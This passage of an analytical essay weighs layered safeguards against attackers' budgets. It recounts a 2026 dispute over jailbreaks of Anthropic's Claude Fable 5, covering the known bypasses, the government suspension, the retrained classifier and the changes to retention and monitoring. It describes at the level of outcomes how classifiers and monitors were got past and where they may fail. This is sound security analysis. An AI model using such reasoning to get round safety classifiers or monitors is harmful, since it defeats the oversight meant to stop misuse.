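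Both positions can be right, depending on the attacker's budget and how the costs of breaking the layers combine. Suppose a defender can spend the same money on either one layer that costs $1 million to break or five layers that cost $50,000 each to break. An attacker can break the five one after another for $250,000 in total. But the strong layer has a 10% chance of containing an unnoticed flaw that an attacker could find and use for $10,000.

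| Attacker's budget | Chance of getting past the strong layer | Chance of getting past the five weak layers |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 0% |
| $500,000 | 10% | 100% |
| $2 million | 100% | 100% |

The five weak layers work better than the strong layer against the poorest attacker, but worse against the one with $500,000. If the weak layers shared a flaw, an attacker might need only $50,000 to get past them all, and they would no longer be better against the poorest attacker. If their requirements conflicted so badly that progress on one undid progress on the others, breaking all five might cost more than $1 million.

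The example also supports zeshen's point. Putting two of the weak layers behind the strong one would cost 40% more. An attacker would then need at least $110,000 even if the strong layer had the flaw, so the poorest attacker would always fail.

Anthropic's experience of replacing two classifiers with one gives Delaney some support. To show that a superhuman AI is safe, he would also prefer one strong argument that people can easily check to several vaguer ones. But he admits that such arguments are hard to find, and that any argument may contain an unforeseen mistake. He did not want the essay to change what anyone was working on.

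### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026 tested many of these measures on a commercial service. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to SC Media, its cyber safeguards used a probe followed by a classifier, much like the final system Cunningham and colleagues tested. The model's own refusals and later analysis of stored traffic were further layers.

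According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the aim was to make jailbreaks either narrow or "very expensive to produce", and to use monitoring to detect and shut down any that succeeded. The 30-day retention was part of this plan. Anthropic did not claim that these layers would stop every attack.

The pre-launch evidence was mixed. Anthropic reported that outside researchers in its reward programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One of its external partners tried single harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But Anthropic also said that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, adds that the institute developed a jailbreak for single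 exchanges within hours and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

Anthropic maintained on 12 June that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. This may be consistent with the institute's result, because a jailbreak can work on long tasks without working on most kinds of cyber request. Still, a few days of expert work is a short time for safeguards meant to make universal jailbreaks very hard to develop. The institute's experts know more than most attackers, but a well-funded group could hire people with similar skills.

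The security group 0DIN reports another outside test in Hall (2026), *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, in which 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked on Fable 5 on the first day. The corresponding numbers were 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Fable 5 therefore seems to have been much harder to jailbreak, though the drop from 91 to 11 probably overstates the improvement because the model's suspension cut testing short. 0DIN also has an interest in showing that jailbreaks are a serious problem. A count of jailbreaks does not measure how much each one would have helped an attacker.

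### The directive and the dispute over severity

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. With better identity checks, it might have been able to keep serving some customers.

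The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. According to CNAS, the administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. CNAS considered the jailbreak's severity unresolved when it published its analysis two weeks later.

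Anthropic's fuller account, given at the end of June, said the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

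The security specialist Katie Moussouris also considered the finding minor. Willison quoted her account, which said the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. According to her, Fable 5 refused one request but helped with a differently worded one, and turning its output into test scripts took several manual steps. Willison thought the government's reaction was absurd because fixing security flaws is among the most important things a coding model does.

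This makes it unlikely that the reported output gave attackers anything new, but it is weaker evidence about what the technique could have achieved. If researchers test a bypass on easy flaws, weaker models can match the results whether or not the bypass also works on hard ones. To settle the question, testers would have to try the same technique on flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to that class of model, but it did not describe such a test.

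Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a serious failure. The technique was a joint bypass because it got past the safeguards, but that alone does not show how dangerous it was. CNAS proposes judging a jailbreak partly by whether it works only in a single exchange or through long tasks where the model acts as an agent, and by how many people could reproduce it. Without an agreed method for these judgements, the government and the company could reach opposite conclusions from the same report.

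Another jailbreak claim in June raised a similar question. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that its strongest protections are classifiers that work separately from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not disable them. Anthropic said that some of the examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to generate genuinely dangerous content. Such a review depends on its monitors, which may miss the same attacks as the classifiers.

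### The return of Fable 5

On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it did not publish the number of cases. A high blocking rate for one technique also doesn't show how well the classifier handles others. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic said the few answers that might get through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

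Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes this assessment and the 99% figure to Anthropic.

The government's decision provides little independent evidence about the classifier. The Bloomberg report *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that cites Anthropic's pledges to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Officials may also have seen test results, but these pledges do not show how hard the safeguards are to break.

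Within days of the repair, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (4 July 2026) reported that a security researcher had announced a new jailbreak on social media, but described the story as a series of online rumours. The claim is too poorly supported to count as evidence that the repair failed. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 later that month is more informative, but it doesn't rule out a bypass by a skilled team with more time.

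Anthropic later changed the retention policy that had been part of its original defence. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, had struggled to use models that required retention. The company worked with more than 100 customers on a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated systems still search the records for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, but any warnings go to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's.

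The warning should work well if an outsider has stolen a bank's login, because the bank wants to stop the thief. It will work less well if the person who receives it is involved in the misuse. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether the automated systems can compare records held by different customers, which they would need to do to recognise an attack spread across accounts stolen from several companies.

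The new system was not ready when Anthropic announced it. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retention. Anthropic said in the same announcement that effective detection requires storing data long enough to compare it across time and accounts, so for those customers it had temporarily given up a layer it considered necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.
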